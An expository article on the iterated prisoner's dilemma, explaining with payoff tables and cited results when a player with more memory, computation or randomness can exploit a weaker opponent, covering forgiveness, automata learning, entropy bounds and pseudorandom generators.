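# Exploiting a computing advantage in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

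## The game, the two players and what counts as an advantage

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. In the iterated version, the same two players meet round after round, and each can react to what the other did before. Textbook game theory assumes that both can compute without limit. Suppose instead that one can compute far more than the other, meaning that it remembers more of the past, does more computation before each move, or both. The question is whether this player can take more than an equal share of the points, and how. It might predict the weaker player's next move and prepare for it. It might also learn how the weaker player reacts, and choose moves that bring out the reactions it wants.

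### One round

In each round, the two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is its opponent's.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives 5, 3, 1 and 0 as the common payoffs, which Robert Axelrod used in a 1984 book on computer tournaments of the game. With these numbers, defecting on a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, and defecting on a defector earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning it is the better move whatever the opponent does. If both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of moves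 from which neither player could gain by changing its own move alone.

### Many rounds

Repetition can give players a reason to cooperate because each can respond to a defection in later rounds, but only if they don't know which round is the last. If both know that the game stops after round 100, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round. Their choices in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, which depends on knowing the last round, applies to every earlier round.

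A strategy for the repeated game specifies a player's next move after every possible history of moves. According to Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the number of strategies in the hundred-round game has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

Two strategies come up often. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A player using the grim strategy cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects in every later round.

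Theorists score the endless game in two ways, and Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, define both. The average payoff is the total over the first *k* rounds divided by *k*, as *k* grows without limit. (Where the average never settles down, they take the lowest level to which it keeps returning.) The alternative is to multiply each later round's payoff by a discount factor δ, a number below 1, so that payoffs *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on are worth

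(1 − δ)(*u*₁ + δ*u*₂ + δ²*u*₃ + …).

The factor in front keeps the result on a per-round scale, so a player who earns 3 points in every round scores 3. A δ close to 1 describes a patient player. The same formula applies to a game that continues after each round with probability δ.

The choice of scoring matters a lot to a player that wants to study its opponent. A thousand rounds of experiments with low payoffs leave its long-run average payoff unchanged if they do no lasting damage, but each of those rounds lowers its score when payoffs are discounted.

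The best reply to an opponent's strategy is whatever earns the most against it. In the single round the best reply is always to defect. In the repeated game it depends on the opponent, as the long-run averages for three simple ways of playing show:

| Opponent's strategy | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Tit for tat | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
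| Grim | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

No single column is best in every row. Constant defection earns 5 points a round against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, but gives up two points a round against tit for tat or grim. Because the best way to play depends on the opponent, knowing more about the opponent can raise a player's score a great deal. This gives a player with spare computing power an opportunity to gain an advantage.

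Whether cooperation is the best reply also depends on how patient the player is. Against grim, a player who defects at once gets 5 in the first round and at most 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 − 4δ. Cooperating throughout is worth 3, which is at least as good once δ reaches 1/2. Tit for tat is more forgiving, since a player can defect, cooperate during one round of retaliation, and then defect again. That alternation is worth 5/(1 + δ), so cooperation is the best reply only when δ is at least 2/3.

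In the repeated game, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. Two patient players using tit for tat are in equilibrium at 3 points each per round, and two players who always defect are in equilibrium at 1 each. There are many other equilibria. By the "folk theorem", in Neyman's version for average payoffs, any pair of averages that the players can produce together is an equilibrium payoff if it gives each player at least its security level. The security level is the average a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In this game it is 1, because a player who always defects never averages less than 1 and never lets the opponent average more.

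Some of these equilibria give the players very unequal scores. Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting, and each will defect for ever if the other departs from this pattern. The alternating player averages 4 and the steady one 1.5. The steady player has no reason to defect, because doing so would lower its average to 1. This arrangement doesn't require one player to be cleverer than the other, so an unequal score alone is poor evidence that computing power produced it.

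### Measuring computing power

Interest in modelling players of limited ability is about as old as the game. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash attributed the failure to reach equilibrium partly to people's inability to reason backwards through a hundred moves. Robert Aumann proposed formal models of such players in 1981. Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) used limits on complexity to explain cooperation in games with a known end. Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) studied players who prefer a simpler machine if it earns them the same.

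The machine in question is a finite automaton. It has a fixed number of internal states, each of which prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Tit for tat and grim each need two states:

| Strategy | State | Move in this state | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
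| Tit for tat | Hostile | Defect | Friendly | Hostile |
| Grim | Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| Grim | Hostile | Defect | Hostile | Hostile |

The two machines differ in one entry. From the hostile state, tit for tat has a way back and grim has none.

The most common measure of a player's power is the number of states it may use. A player who wants to punish each defection for exactly three rounds and then forgive needs at least four states, one for cooperating and three for counting the rounds of punishment. In Neyman's more principled interpretation, the states correspond to plans for the rest of the game. A strategy leaves the player with such a plan after any history, and the smallest automaton for that strategy has exactly one state for each different plan. The number of states therefore measures how many situations a player can tell apart. Rubinstein called the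 measure naive because it ignores how complicated the rules for moving between states may be.

Another approach counts how many recent rounds a player can look back on. *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Gaffney, Harper and Knight, 2019) defines memory depth as the smallest number of past rounds, including the player's own moves, that suffices to choose the next move. Tit for tat has depth one. Grim also has depth one, because it defects if either player defected in the last round, and its own last move shows whether it was already defecting. If it could not see its own moves, it would need the whole history.

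Each round has four possible outcomes, so a player that remembers *m* rounds may need an automaton with up to 4ᵐ states, which is over a million for ten rounds. But even a small automaton can need an unlimited memory of past rounds. Gaffney and colleagues describe a two-state machine that switches state whenever the opponent cooperates. It forgives a defection in one state and retaliates in the other, so its response to the next defection depends on whether the opponent has cooperated an odd or an even number of times. After a long run of mutual cooperation, it is impossible to tell which from the recent rounds alone.

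A longer memory is also less of an advantage than one might expect. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) reports William Press and Freeman Dyson's result that a memory-one player's long-run payoff against any opponent is the same as it would be against some opponent that also remembers only one round. A long memory therefore can't produce any long-run result against such a player that a one-round memory couldn't. It may still help the stronger player find out which four probabilities its opponent is using.

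Computer scientists prefer to limit the time a player spends on each move. Fortnow and Whang sort strategies into four classes, each strictly containing the one before. The first contains the strategies that finite automata can carry out. The second contains the polynomial-time strategies, for which the work before round *r* grows no faster than some fixed power of *r*. The third contains all strategies that a computer program could carry out, and the fourth contains all strategies, including those that no program can compute. The polynomial-time limit has a loophole, because the computation it allows grows with the length of the game. A player can make simple moves for exponentially many rounds and then use the accumulated allowance for an enormous calculation. To close this loophole, Fortnow and Whang also ask how many rounds a strategy needs before its average payoff comes close to its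 final value.

Access to true randomness is a separate resource. A one-state machine that tosses a fair coin each round has almost no memory, yet its moves never settle into a cycle. Neyman notes that a player can't reproduce this by choosing a deterministic automaton at random before the game and then sticking to it, however many states the automaton has. Entropy measures how much randomness a strategy uses, and one toss of a fair coin has one bit of entropy.

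These measures do not form a single scale of strength. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) compares automata with perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold, and finds that neither kind of machine can carry out all the strategies of the other. "Stronger" therefore has a definite meaning only once we specify which resource the player has more of. Even the weaker player may follow complex strategies, since the limits in this literature can be very large, as *Limits of correlation* points out.

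### What it takes to exploit an opponent

From here on, a player exploits its opponent if it averages more points per round than mutual cooperation gives, while the opponent averages fewer. With the payoffs above, the player must average more than 3. The opponent must then average less than 3, because the two scores never total more than 6 in a round. Outscoring the opponent is not enough, since a player that averages 2 against an opponent averaging 1 still earns less than it would from mutual cooperation.

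The exploiter can average more than 3 per round only if the opponent sometimes cooperates while the exploiter defects. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the exploiter can get 5 every round and leave the opponent with 0. If the opponent will not accept less than its security level of 1, the exploiter can average at most 13/3, or about 4.33, by defecting on a cooperator in two thirds of the rounds and sharing cooperation in the rest. The weaker player needs hardly any computing power to enforce this limit, since constant defection takes a single state. It is vulnerable because it wants more than 1 and must cooperate some of the time to get it.

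When players are impatient, one can exploit the other without any computing advantage. At δ = 0.6, a player who alternates against tit for tat earns 3.125 and leaves its opponent 1.875, because it receives the 5 before the 0. As δ approaches 1, both payoffs approach 2.5. A computing advantage is therefore best tested between patient players, where this effect disappears.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the stronger player has to find a pattern in the weaker player's moves that it can exploit. The weaker player cannot remove a pattern if it lacks the resources to detect or avoid it, or if dropping it would mean giving up something it needs. For example, a deterministic automaton with ten states, facing an opponent that makes the same move every round, must fall into a cycle of at most ten rounds. It would need more states or some randomness to escape that limit. Tit for tat illustrates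 the second case. Its player could easily stop answering every defection with a defection, but that response makes cooperation the best reply to tit for tat.

The stronger player has to find such patterns from its opponent's moves alone, because the opponent's program stays hidden. Players who can read one another's programs before they move are the subject of a separate literature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses under the heading of transparency. Seeing only moves is a handicap however much computing power the stronger player has. As long as it cooperates, an opponent using tit for tat, one using grim and one that always cooperates will all cooperate in every round. It can tell them apart only by defecting, and if the opponent is using grim, a single defection cuts the stronger player's average from 3 to at most 1 for the rest of the game.

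## When predicting the opponent pays and when it does not

The stronger player should check how much predicting its opponent's moves would help before it spends time studying the opponent. In some games, a player who knows the opponent's next move can win every round, but in the prisoner's dilemma that knowledge doesn't help by itself.

### Prediction and influence

Matching pennies is the standard example of a game that rewards prediction. Each player chooses heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. If the matcher knows the other player will choose tails, it chooses tails too and wins. It averages 0 points against an opponent who chooses by flipping a fair coin, if it can't foresee the result.

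Defection is dominant in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a player who cares only about the current round defects even if it can predict the opponent's move perfectly. Defecting earns 5 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if the opponent defects, and a correct prediction doesn't change which of these the player gets.

Fortnow and Whang turn this difference into a criterion by comparing the best payoff a player could get in a round if the opponent made one move with the best payoff if the opponent made the other. Both are 1 in matching pennies, but they are 5 and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. (They use 4 instead of 5, which makes no difference here.) If the two payoffs differ, the opponent can reward or punish the player for its earlier moves by choosing which one the player can get. If they are the same, the opponent can't do this to a player who can predict its moves.

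*Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) makes the same point with two nearly identical games. In both, each player chooses 0 or 1. In "penny-matching", the player scores one point only for making the same choice as the opponent. In "contract", the player scores one point only if both choose 1, as a contract is valid only if both parties sign it. The payoffs differ only when both players choose 0, which earns a point in penny-matching and nothing in contract.

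| Game | Opponent's move | Player's best move this round | Payoff from that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penny-matching | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Penny-matching | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contract | 0 | Either | 0 |
| Contract | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | 1 |

In contract, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who considers only the current round doesn't need to predict the opponent's choice, because choosing 1 is never worse than choosing 0. To do well over many rounds, the player may have to get the opponent to choose 1 more often.

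Freund and colleagues study a family of opponents against which taking every available point can lower a player's total score. These opponents choose 1 only if the player made a "sacrifice" at certain points in the recent past, meaning a round in which the opponent chose 1 and the player gave up the point by choosing 0. Suppose that an opponent checks the last two rounds and that the game begins just after a sacrifice. A player who predicts this opponent perfectly and takes every available point scores in rounds 1 and 2. The opponent then chooses 0 in round 3, because the last two rounds contain no sacrifice. The player can't make another sacrifice unless the opponent chooses 1, so the opponent chooses 0 forever and the player never scores again. A player who instead makes a sacrifice in every odd-numbered round scores in every even-numbered round. In penny-matching, simple prediction would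 be perfect against the same opponent, because matching a 0 scores as much as matching a 1.

A player can sometimes influence the opponent with less planning. Freund and colleagues describe an opponent that chooses 1 whenever the player has scored in less than a fixed share of the rounds so far. Against this opponent, no strategy does better in the long run than always choosing 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, too, the value of prediction depends on the opponent. If the opponent follows a fixed sequence of moves, the player can't influence it, so the best reply is to defect in every round and knowing the sequence doesn't help. Tit for tat is also easy to predict, yet a patient player can't average more than 3 against it. A player can gain only from knowing the opponent's reaction rule, meaning how its future moves depend on what the player does now.

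### A safe strategy that needs no randomness

In matching pennies, a fully predictable player can lose every round. Its only protection is to toss a fair coin each time, which takes *n* random bits over *n* rounds. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) showed in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if a player has fewer than (1 − γ)*n* random bits, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least γ points per round from it on average. In a hundred-round game, for example, a player with fewer than 75 bits can expect to lose at least 25 points to such an opponent.

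Games other than matching pennies can also require this randomness. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, studied two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If equilibrium in a single round of such a game requires randomness, equilibrium in the repeated game requires an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

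In the prisoner's dilemma, the weaker player can guarantee its security level of 1 without randomness by always defecting. This holds even if the stronger player knows all its moves in advance. The stronger player's best response is then to defect as well, which gives it 1 too.

The weaker player can also switch to constant defection at any point, for example if it has been cooperating and sees its average payoff drop towards 1. After that, nothing the stronger player has learned about it will be of any use.

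### A predictable forgiver

A player can still gain a lot by predicting an opponent that cooperates. For example, in a game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the weaker player might play tit for tat but also toss a weighted coin every round, whether or not it needs the result. The coin comes up "forgive" with probability 1/4, and the weaker player then cooperates even if its opponent has just defected.

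Suppose first that the coin is truly random. If the stronger player defects once during mutual cooperation, it gets 5 points instead of 3. If it then goes back to cooperating, the opponent retaliates in the next round with probability 3/4, and the stronger player gets 0 instead of 3. The defection therefore gains 2 points but loses an average of 2.25, for a net loss of a quarter of a point.

Longer runs of defection do no better. A defection gains only 1 if the weaker player is defecting at the time. If the stronger player defects again in the next round, retaliation would cut its payoff in that round from 5 to 1, but because retaliation isn't certain, the average loss is 3. So every defection gains at most 2 and loses at least 2.25 on average, and a patient player's best reply is to cooperate throughout. Because the loss comes one round after the gain, cooperation is the best reply only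 if the discount factor is at least 8/9, which requires more patience than the 2/3 needed against strict tit for tat.

Now suppose that the stronger player can predict the coin tosses, perhaps because a simple program generates them. Before each round, it predicts the toss that will decide the weaker player's response in the next round. If that toss is "forgive", it defects and gains 2 without losing anything later. Otherwise it cooperates, since by defecting it would gain at most 2 and lose at least 3. The weaker player therefore never retaliates. In a quarter of the rounds, the stronger player gets 5 and the weaker player gets 0. In the rest, both get 3. The stronger player averages 3.5 per round and the weaker player averages 2.25.

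| Stronger player's behaviour | Stronger player's average | Weaker player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Alternates between defecting and cooperating | 2.875 | 2.25 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0.75 |
| Defects only when the next toss is "forgive" | 3.5 | 2.25 |

The result in the last row meets the definition of exploitation, and only a player who can predict the coin can achieve it. The weaker player's actual moves are easy to predict because it cooperates in every round, so the stronger player's advantage comes from predicting how the weaker player would respond to a defection. The arrangement can last because the weaker player would earn only 1 if it switched to always defecting.

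Even an imperfect forecast can be useful. An isolated defection gains 2 points, then loses 3 if the opponent doesn't forgive it, so it breaks even when the chance of forgiveness is 1/3. The stronger player therefore only needs to identify rounds in which the chance is above 1/3, rather than the usual 1/4. In rounds where the chance is 1/2, each isolated defection gains half a point on average.

It matters that the weaker player tosses its coin in every round, which is a realistic assumption for computer programs. In Robert Axelrod's second tournament, each of the 63 submitted programs received a random number as an input on every turn. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code to run again and describe this set-up in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*.

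If the weaker player tossed its coin only after a defection, foreseeing the tosses would be worth much less. The stronger player could no longer wait for a "forgive" while cooperating. To get past an unforgiving toss, it would have to defect and accept the retaliation, losing at least 1 overall. On average there are three such tosses for every "forgive", and exploiting a "forgive" gains the stronger player at most 2. So over a long game without accidental defections, it would do no better than by cooperating.

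The example also qualifies an older argument for forgiveness. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that some unconditional generosity could fix tit for tat's weakness in games with errors without exposing the player to exploitation. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, Molander's rate was one forgiven defection in three. With these payoffs, that is the highest rate at which an opponent gains nothing by defecting, provided it can't predict which defections will be forgiven. Discover adds that the figure is only an average, and that letting the opponent know when forgiveness is coming would be a big mistake.

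### Why the weaker player keeps forgiving

The weaker player could remove this pattern by never forgiving. Strict tit for tat uses no coin flips, so the stronger player would have none to predict. But forgiveness is useful when players sometimes make the wrong move or misread their opponent's.

Suppose that two players, A and B, are cooperating under strict tit for tat, and A defects by accident in round 10. In round 11, B retaliates, while A cooperates because B cooperated in round 10. In round 12, A retaliates and B cooperates. They continue to take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each per round, until there is another error. That error may restore cooperation, or it may leave both players defecting, at 1 point each per round, until a further error. Misreading a cooperative move as a defection starts the same sequence.

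Over a long game, the players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) report in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* that each player's average is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25. Two players who chose every move by tossing a fair coin would average the same. Making errors rarer doesn't raise the average in the long run, because each bad spell then lasts longer.

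Forgiveness ends these spells sooner, but it also gives an opponent who can foresee the coin more chances to defect without retaliation. The next table shows both effects. The second column assumes two players with the same forgiveness rate and independent, truly random coins, each making the wrong move 1% of the time. The last two columns assume no errors and a stronger player who foresees every toss.

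| Chance of forgiving a defection | Average against a copy of itself, with 1% errors | Weaker player's average if the stronger player foresees the coin | Stronger player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 2.83 | 2.85 | 3.10 |
| 10% | 2.91 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| 25% | 2.96 | 2.25 | 3.50 |
| 33.3% | 2.97 | 2.00 | 3.67 |

A weaker player that forgives 5% of defections recovers more than three quarters of the points it loses to errors under strict tit for tat, while a stronger player that can predict when it will forgive can take only 0.15 points a round from it. A weaker player that suspects its forgiveness is predictable therefore has good reason to forgive less often, but not to stop.

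Whether the weaker player needs to forgive depends on its opponents. Long runs of retaliation happen only when both players retaliate. With 1% errors, the formulas of Imhof and colleagues give a strict tit-for-tat player about 3.01 against an opponent that always tries to cooperate, and give that opponent about 2.96. A stronger player could also end the cycle by accepting one retaliation and returning to cooperation. The weaker player needs to forgive if it can't count on this, for example because it also meets players who retaliate as strictly as it does.

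In the reconstructed tournament, which had a more varied field, tit for tat won about 63% of the 25,000 reruns that Knight and colleagues carried out without errors. When they reversed 1% of moves at random, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat lost its lead. One of the programs that overtook it, by Otto Borufsen, plays much like tit for tat but can escape from alternating and mutual defection. Success depended on more than repairing errors, since the winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, compared with 70% for tit for tat. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would probably have made their programs more forgiving if the original rules had included errors.

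The weaker player could also correct errors without a coin. A player using "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperation. A stronger player has no random forgiveness to foresee, but win-stay, lose-shift cooperates in every second round against an opponent that always defects. With no errors, the defector averages 3, the same as from mutual cooperation, and the player using win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.5, half its security level.

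## Patterns left by limited memory, computation and randomness

The predictable forgiver loses points because it lacks true randomness and uses a program to generate its coin tosses. A player that is short of memory or computing time also moves in patterns it can't avoid. To find these patterns, the stronger player needs evidence from playing and enough computation to interpret it. How much it needs of each depends on what the weaker player lacks.

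### Limited memory

Suppose both players are deterministic automata, the weaker with ten states and the stronger with 1,000. Their current states together determine both moves and both next states. There are 10,000 pairs of states, so by round 10,001 the players must have returned to an earlier pair, and from then on they repeat the same cycle. The weaker player can't detect a long cycle, because ten states let it distinguish only ten situations.

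The stronger player can shorten the cycle by simplifying its own moves. If it always cooperates, the cycle depends only on the weaker player's state and is at most ten rounds long. Twenty rounds are then enough to predict the weaker player's later moves, because any two ten-state machines that respond identically to twenty rounds of cooperation will keep responding identically as long as the cooperation continues. But the stronger player learns only how its opponent responds to unbroken cooperation.

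The stronger player can use the halving algorithm to predict the weaker player while varying its own moves. The algorithm starts with a list of every machine the weaker player could be using. Before each round, it works out what each machine on the list would do next and predicts the majority's move. After the round, it crosses off every machine that would have moved differently from the weaker player.

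Two-state machines make a small example. Each state has a move, a next state if the opponent cooperates and a next state if the opponent defects, with two options for each. That makes eight combinations per state and 8 × 8 = 64 machines. Suppose the weaker player uses tit for tat, and the stronger player's first five moves are defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect, defect.

| Round | Machines that would cooperate | Machines that would defect | Tit for tat's move | Machines left |
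|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | Cooperate | 32 |
| 2 | 24 | 8 | Defect | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Cooperate | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Cooperate | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | Defect | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Defect | 1 |

After six rounds, only tit for tat remains. The stronger player has made at most five wrong predictions, even if it guessed wrong at every tie. If it had cooperated throughout, 24 machines would have stayed on the list forever. Its predictions would have been correct from the second round on, but it would never have learned how its opponent would respond to a defection.

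The same method works for ten states, at a much higher price. Each state now has 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 possible combinations, which makes 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, machines. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining machines drop off the list, so after 76 wrong predictions at most one is left. The weaker player's own machine never drops off, which means that a 77th wrong prediction is impossible. This holds however long the game lasts and whatever the stronger player does. (The count includes machines that differ only in how their states are numbered. If the list contains each strategy only once, the limit falls to 57.)

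| States | Machines on the list | Maximum number of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁸ | 28 |
| 10 | 10²³ | 76 |
| 20 | 10⁵⁸ | 192 |

The number of mistakes rises slowly with the number of states, while the length of the list grows very quickly. A computer that checks a billion machines a second would get through the five-state list in a third of a second, but would need about three million years for the ten-state list. A player can therefore defend itself against this method by using a few more states, and the stronger player needs a vast computing advantage to keep up. Methods other than halving face this problem too. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved in 1993 that in zero-sum games a larger automaton gains almost nothing from its size unless it is exponentially larger than its opponent.

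Halving also assumes that the weaker player never slips, because a single accidental move would remove the correct machine from the list. The stronger player can avoid this by halving a machine's vote after each wrong prediction instead of deleting the machine. Each wrong majority prediction then reduces the total vote by at least a quarter, while the correct machine loses half its vote only when the weaker player slips. If the weaker player slips *s* times, the number of wrong majority predictions is at most (76.4 + *s*)/0.415. For a ten-state player that slips 1% of the time, the bound is about 425 wrong predictions in 10,000 rounds, of which about 100 would be unavoidable even for someone who knew the machine.

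### Limited computing time

A player that can run any program within a time limit has infinitely many possible strategies, so the stronger player can't give each of them an equal vote, but it can give shorter programs more weight. A program of *k* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, in an encoding that keeps the total weight of all programs at 1 or less. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight, while the weaker player's program always keeps its starting weight. If that program has *k* bits, the stronger player makes at most *k* wrong predictions. Against a deterministic player with a program of 8,000 bits, or about a thousand characters, it makes at most 8,000 wrong predictions, even in a game of a billion rounds.

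For this, the stronger player must be able to run every program in the weaker player's class, up to the maximum length it considers. The time limit ensures that each simulation ends. Without one, some programs on the list would run forever without choosing a move, and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

The weaker player can evade any predictor that it has time to run. In matching pennies, for example, it can run the predictor and play the opposite of the move it predicts. It can't do this if the predictor takes too long to run. For the same reason, the weaker player can't be sure that its own moves are free of patterns. Every test it has time to run may find nothing, even though a longer calculation would show that a simple rule produces all the moves.

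A player can win a little without simulating a whole class of programs. *Game Derandomization* (Epstein, 2024) proves that for each deterministic opponent, except exotic ones that encode a lot of information about which programs halt, some much simpler player wins by a small margin. In a version of matching pennies with *N* rounds, a player that tosses a fair coin averages 0 points, but about one time in six it scores more than √*N*, whatever its opponent does. About a sixth of all possible sequences of moves must therefore beat a given deterministic opponent by that margin. Epstein shows that when so many sequences win, at least one of them has a very short description. In other zero-sum games, the margin is √*N* times a constant that depends on the payoffs.

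The winning margin is small. Over 10,000 rounds, √*N* is 100 points, or 0.01 per round. Over a million rounds, it is 1,000 points, or 0.001 per round. A player that could predict every move would earn one point per round.

Epstein also has a version for opponents that run in polynomial time, based on an unproved assumption about how hard some computations are. In this version, the description of the winning player grows only with the logarithm of *N*, and a computer can unpack it in polynomial time. Neither version provides a way to find the winning player, which differs from one opponent to another. The stronger player has only one game to find it and can't replay the same rounds with each candidate. Epstein's result rules out a deterministic strategy for matching pennies that is safe against all simple opponents, but it doesn't give the stronger player a usable method of attack.

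### Limited randomness

A player that chooses its moves by tossing coins can avoid both kinds of prediction. Budinich and Fortnow's result for matching pennies counted coin tosses, and Hubáček and colleagues extended it to entropy, which also covers biased choices. A choice between two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, for example, has 0.47 bits of entropy. Their result implies that a player with 700 bits of entropy for 1,000 rounds of matching pennies can expect to lose at least 0.3 points per round to an opponent with unlimited computing power.

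The proof tracks the entropy that the weaker player uses. In each round, the stronger player works out which move the weaker player is more likely to make, given the play so far, and matches it. If that move has probability *p*, the stronger player expects to win 2*p* − 1 points.

| Probability of the likelier move | Stronger player's expected gain | Entropy used, in bits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
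| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gain and entropy add up to at least 1 for any value of *p*, so over 1,000 rounds they add up to at least 1,000. The weaker player has only 700 bits to use, so the stronger player gains at least 300 points.

The weaker player can limit its loss to about this amount by tossing a fair coin in 700 rounds and accepting that it will lose the other 300. If it instead spread its randomness evenly, at 0.7 bits per round, it would play its more likely move with a probability of about 0.81 and lose 0.62 points per round instead of 0.3. According to Hubáček and colleagues, Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada worked out the general rule for zero-sum games in 2000. They started with the payoff a player can guarantee itself in a single round with a given amount of entropy. Over a long game, the player can do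 as well as the best mixture of such rounds, some with more entropy and some with less.

To collect its 300 points, the stronger player must know the weaker player's strategy and be able to calculate the probability of each move. It doesn't need to know the strategy exactly. If it is unsure which of 2⁵⁰ equally likely programs it faces, the uncertainty adds at most 50 bits to the entropy, and it can still win at least 0.25 per round on average. The calculation is the main difficulty, because a direct method would go through all of the roughly 5 × 10²¹⁰ possible results of the 700 tosses.

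### Games in which low entropy does no harm

These losses are certain only in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Hubáček and colleagues give an example of a different game in which a shortage of randomness yields the opponent nothing. They add two moves for each player to matching pennies:

| | Left | Heads | Tails | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
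| **Heads** | 0, −1 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In every equilibrium of this game, each player needs at least one random bit per round. If the column player instead always chooses Left, which takes no randomness, the row player gets 0 whatever it does. The row player could have guaranteed itself 0 anyway by always choosing Up, so it gains nothing from the column player's predictability, even though the column player may lose a point per round by being predictable.

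In another of their examples, the threat of punishment largely replaces randomness. Two players can cooperate for 3 points each, play matching pennies for 1 and −1, or punish. A player that chooses heads or tails against a cooperator gets 6, but a player facing punishment can't get more than −3. The players are in equilibrium if they cooperate until the last round, each choose heads or tails at random in that round, and punish any earlier departure for the rest of the game. A player that departs early gains at most 3 points and then loses at least as many through punishment. Each player needs just one random bit, even in a game of a million rounds, because its opponent can't profit from foreseeing the moves before the last round.

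In the prisoner's dilemma, too, a player needs randomness only if its strategy depends on it, as the predictable forgiver's does.

### Pseudorandom generators

A weaker player with only a few random bits can use them as the seed for a pseudorandom generator, which produces a long sequence that no polynomial-time observer can distinguish from true coin tosses. Equivalently, no such observer can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

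Suppose a player uses a pseudorandom generator to turn a 100-bit seed into its moves for 1,000 rounds of matching pennies. An opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least 0.9 points per round, because the whole sequence contains only 100 bits of entropy. If a polynomial-time opponent could also win, say, 0.1 points per round, its score could be used to test whether a sequence was truly random, since it would average 0 against true coin tosses. The test would run in polynomial time, and the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out any such test. A polynomial-time opponent therefore doesn't have enough time to exploit the player's lack of entropy.

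The same argument shows that a polynomial-time player can't exploit the forgiver. A patient player can't average more than 3 against true coin tosses, so a polynomial-time player that averaged clearly more than 3 against the generator could be used to tell the generator's output from true coin tosses.

No one has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-time method can reliably reverse on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since recovering the primes from their product seems much harder.

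If one-way functions don't exist, the weaker player loses this protection. Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum showed in 2006 that a polynomial-time learner could then recover enough about a hidden random seed to predict what comes next. The number of observations it needs grows in proportion to the length of the seed.

Hubáček and colleagues turn this learner into a strategy for zero-sum games. In matching pennies, the stronger player tosses a fair coin each round, which keeps its average payoff at 0, while the learner is trained on the opponent's moves. When the learner can forecast the next move, the stronger player acts on the forecast. This strategy beats any polynomial-time opponent that uses few random bits compared with the number of rounds.

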